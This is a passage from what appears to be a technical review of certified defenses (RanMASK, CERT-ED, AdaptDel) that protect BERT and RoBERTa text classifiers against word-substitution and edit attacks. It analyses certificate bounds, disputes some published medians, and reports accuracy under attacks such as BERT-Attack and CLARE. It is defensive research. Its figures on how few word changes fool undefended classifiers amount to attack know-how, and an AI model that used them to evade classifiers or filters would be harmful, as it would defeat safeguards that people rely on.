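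Setting $\beta = 1$ avoids the problem. In the preprint of the same paper, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attribute this choice to Levine and Feizi's 2020 image defense, which inspired RanMASK, and present their own smaller value as an improvement. A defender could also estimate $\beta$ for every possible set of positions and use the highest value, with a margin for sampling error that holds for all the estimates at once. A 40-word text has 658,008 possible sets of five positions.

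A brief search found no later paper that calls the averaging step unsound, though one may exist. *RobustMask* (2025) adopts the step for systems that rank search results, after a 100-example check that again compares averages. Wang and colleagues also use the vote share for the corresponding factor in CluCERT.

Other methods avoid the step. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* analyzes a defense that hides each word independently with probability $q$. The chance that a copy hides all $d$ changed words is $q^d$, so the correct label keeps at least $p - (1 - q^d)$ of the vote, where $p$ is its original share. This corresponds to $\beta = 1$. With $q = 0.9$, five changed words and an original share of 0.9, the guaranteed share is 0.49, just short of a majority.

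*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applies random masking to large language models. The model first fills in the masked words, or deletes the masks if there are too many, and then classifies the result. The argument about identical copies still holds with this added step, because the model receives only the masked copy and hidden words can't influence it.

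### How many words RanMASK covers

Zeng and colleagues report the median certified robustness, which is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts have a certificate. Misclassified texts count as uncertified. Their best medians are five words on AG News and two on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts.

| Words hidden (%) | AG News, clean accuracy (%) | AG News, reported median | SST-2, clean accuracy (%) | SST-2, reported median |
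|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60 | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70 | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | None |
| 95 | 85.8 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Hiding more words lets a certificate cover more changes but reduces accuracy, and accuracy falls much more for sentiment than for news topics. A news article usually has several words that indicate its topic, and four visible words out of 40 often include one. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, such as "love". If more than half of the copies of the sentence hide "love", most of the votes are based on words that don't indicate the sentiment. With 90% of the words hidden, the SST-2 classifier did no better than guessing.

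The reported medians are probably one word too high. When RanMASK hides 40% of the words, any particular word is hidden in only 40% of the copies. That is less than a majority, so the theorem can't certify even one changed word, whatever the value of $\beta$. But the table lists a median of one at this rate for both datasets. The discrepancy arises because the published algorithm raises $d$ as long as the condition holds and then returns the first value that fails the condition.

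Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News in *CERT-ED* and got medians of two, four and four words when it hid 80%, 90% and 95% of the text. Zeng and colleagues report three, five and five. *CERT-ED* doesn't explain the difference, which is exactly one word each time. The best medians are therefore probably four words on AG News and one on SST-2, before any correction for $\beta$.

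### How many words attacks change

AG News articles average 43 words in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. In its successful attacks on this dataset, BERT-Attack changed 15.4% of the words, which would be 6.6 words in an article of that length. This is more than the reported median of five and the probable median of four. It also exceeds the theoretical maximum, because if each copy of a 43-word article shows four words, no certificate can cover more than six changes, even if every copy gets the correct label.

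The two figures come from different models. BERT-Attack's average is for an undefended BERT classifier, and an attacker would probably have to change more words to fool a RoBERTa classifier trained on masked texts. The number of changes also varies a lot around the average. Some attacks succeed after one or two replacements, but on any text with a valid certificate for four words, an attacker needs at least five.

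The gap is wider for long reviews. BERT-Attack changed about nine words in an average IMDB review, while RanMASK's median certificate on IMDB covered changes to two words when Huang and colleagues hid 90% of the words.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK directly. The table shows accuracy under BERT-Attack with RoBERTa.

| Data | Words hidden (%) | No defense (%) | RanMASK, averaged scores (%) | RanMASK, votes (%) |
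|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 41.1 |
| IMDB | 30 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| SNLI | 15 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

Only the AG News classifier can have certificates. The other three hide less than half of the text in each copy, so any single word is visible in most copies. Any robustness they have comes from training and averaging, as with the uncertified defenses in the 2021 benchmark.

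The gain with averaged scores was small even on AG News. It was larger with BERT as the underlying network, where accuracy rose from 16.3% without a defense to 38.3% with averaged scores and 46.3% with votes.

A variant of RanMASK hides words more often if a language model gives them a low probability in the sentence, since an attacker may have put them there. This raised accuracy under BERT-Attack on SST-2 from 11.4% to 22.8%. But the theorem assumes that every set of positions is equally likely to be hidden, so it doesn't apply to this variant.

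### Deleting words

Inserting one word takes a text outside RanMASK's perturbation set. CLARE changed only 6.1% of the words in AG News articles, or about two or three per article, but some of its changes were insertions and merges. CERT-ED covers insertions and merges as well as substitutions. It deletes each word independently with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and takes a vote among the shortened copies. If CERT-ED deletes an attacker's inserted word from a copy, that copy could also have come from the original text.

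The certificate is for an edit distance, the smallest number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Replacements are the worst case. The chance that a copy deletes all $r$ replaced words is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the correct label $y$ can lose at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the vote, and the runner-up $y'$ can gain at most the same amount. The label is safe if

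$$p_y - p_{y'} > 2\,(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}).$$

This is SAFER's condition with a different overlap, and none of its terms depend on which words the attacker picks. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a deletion rate of 90%, it holds for up to four edits, the same number as in the RanMASK example with $\beta = 1$. Even a unanimous vote allows only six edits, because $0.9^7$ is less than 0.5.

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' results for RoBERTa at a deletion rate of 90%. SpamAssassin contains emails, LUN contains reliable and unreliable news, and SatNews contains satirical and real news.

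| Data (average words) | Clean accuracy, no defense / CERT-ED (%) | Median certified edits | Accuracy under BERT-Attack, no defense / CERT-ED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 94.8 / 91.7 | 3 | 29.0 / 54.4 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5 / 88.3 | 2 | 9.2 / 55.3 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0 / 97.8 | 6 | 54.6 / 94.7 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2 / 98.3 | 6 | 57.2 / 92.4 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.2 / 93.2 | 5 | 51.3 / 83.3 |

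For SpamAssassin and LUN, the median equals the theoretical maximum, so the copies of at least half of these texts must vote almost unanimously. Higher deletion rates then raise the median. At 99%, it rose to 25 edits for SpamAssassin, although accuracy fell to 84.2%. The same rate gave a median of six edits for IMDB but reduced accuracy to 68.0%.

On AG News, RanMASK's median was one word higher than CERT-ED's. Huang and colleagues suggest that masks suit short texts better because they keep the text's length and the positions of the visible words. The estimate of $\beta$ may also contribute to the difference, if the rerun kept it. For a 40-word text with four changed words, RanMASK needs a vote share of 77.6% when $\beta$ equals the vote share, but 85.6% when $\beta = 1$. CERT-ED needs about 84.4% if all the other votes go to one label.

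The figures for accuracy under attack are less reliable than the certificates. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Under CLARE, CERT-ED's accuracy on SatNews was 93.2%, the same as without an attack, because every attack timed out. The attacker also had access only to the vote shares from 100 copies, which can make it hard for a greedy search to detect progress.

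Text-CRS also has certificates for inserted and deleted words, but Huang and colleagues show that these don't translate into an edit distance. Text-CRS treats a deletion partly as a reordering and allows words to move a total distance of at most the length of the text. Deleting the first of 40 words moves the other 39 forward by one place each and sends an empty slot 39 places to the end, a total of 78, which is more than the maximum of 40. For any text longer than two words, the certificates therefore don't guarantee that the label stays the same after every single deletion or insertion.

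### Deleting more from longer texts

With a fixed deletion rate, a 50-word text and a 500-word text have the same maximum radius, though the longer one could lose a larger share of its words and still be understandable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the length:

$$p_{\text{del}}(x) = \max\big(p_{\min},\; 1 - m/h\big),$$

where $h$ is again the number of words and $m$ is roughly the number to keep. For IMDB, they set $p_{\min}$ to 0.9 and $m$ to 23. A review of average length loses 90% of its words, and one twice as long loses 95%, so both keep about 23. At a rate of 95%, a unanimous vote can certify up to 13 edits instead of six.

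Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they change the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. The copies of the original and altered texts then come from different distributions, and Huang and colleagues bound the worst case by solving a knapsack problem. An attacker who only replaces words does not change the length, so the simpler condition from CERT-ED still applies.

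A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the training texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The table shows the mean number of certified edits and counts misclassified texts as zero. The fixed rates are 90%. Yelp has five possible labels.

| Data | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
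| IMDB | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 5.09 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean certificate size for SpamAssassin and LUN, but lost about one point of accuracy on SpamAssassin and three on LUN. For film reviews, the mean grew by only about half an edit. Larger certificates didn't raise accuracy under BERT-Attack, which was 57.5% for AdaptDel and 58.0% for CERT-ED on 200 IMDB reviews.

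All these certificates take a lot of computation because the network has to label thousands of copies of each text. On a data-center graphics processor, certifying one IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing the full certificate with a faster test. The test's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average rate at which the test accepts a text whose label an attacker can change, and doesn't prove anything about an individual text.

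### Any word, but only a few of them

Dropping the list solves several of the problems that contextual substitutes cause. A certificate for four arbitrary replacements covers both BAE's candidates, even though they change during the attack, and words that BERT assembles from pieces. It is also easier to use on a text that an attacker may already have altered. If the received text $x'$ differs from the original $x$ in at most four words, then $x$ is also within four replacements of $x'$, so a certificate for $x'$ guarantees that $x$ has the same label.

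In return, the attacker may change only a few words. The list-based perturbation sets of Jia and colleagues have a median of $10^{31}$ members for IMDB reviews, because every word with a listed synonym may change at once. CERT-ED's median certificate for IMDB covers roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ texts, all within two edits of the original. Neither kind of set contains the other, since replacing ten words with listed synonyms exceeds the two edits, and replacing even one word with an unlisted synonym falls outside the list-based set.

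A certificate for arbitrary words also covers replacements that should change the label. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as a text similar enough to the original to keep its correct label. But their proof does not use this condition, so the guarantee covers replacing "best" with "worst" as well as with "finest". In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change what a text means. In *AdaptDel*, they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

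Nearby texts with different labels limit how large the radius should be, much as chains of synonyms limit list-based certificates. If a classifier correctly labels two texts that have different labels and differ in $m$ words, their certified radii must add up to less than $m$. Otherwise, some text within both radii would need both labels. When changing one word reverses the sentiment of a sentence, $m$ is 1 and both radii must be zero.

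More words can change in a long review without changing its sentiment, because the writer usually expresses the same opinion several times. Spam allows even more changes, since changing a few words rarely turns an advertisement into a personal email. The texts in IMDB and SpamAssassin are about equally long, and their medians of two and six edits fit this difference between the tasks.
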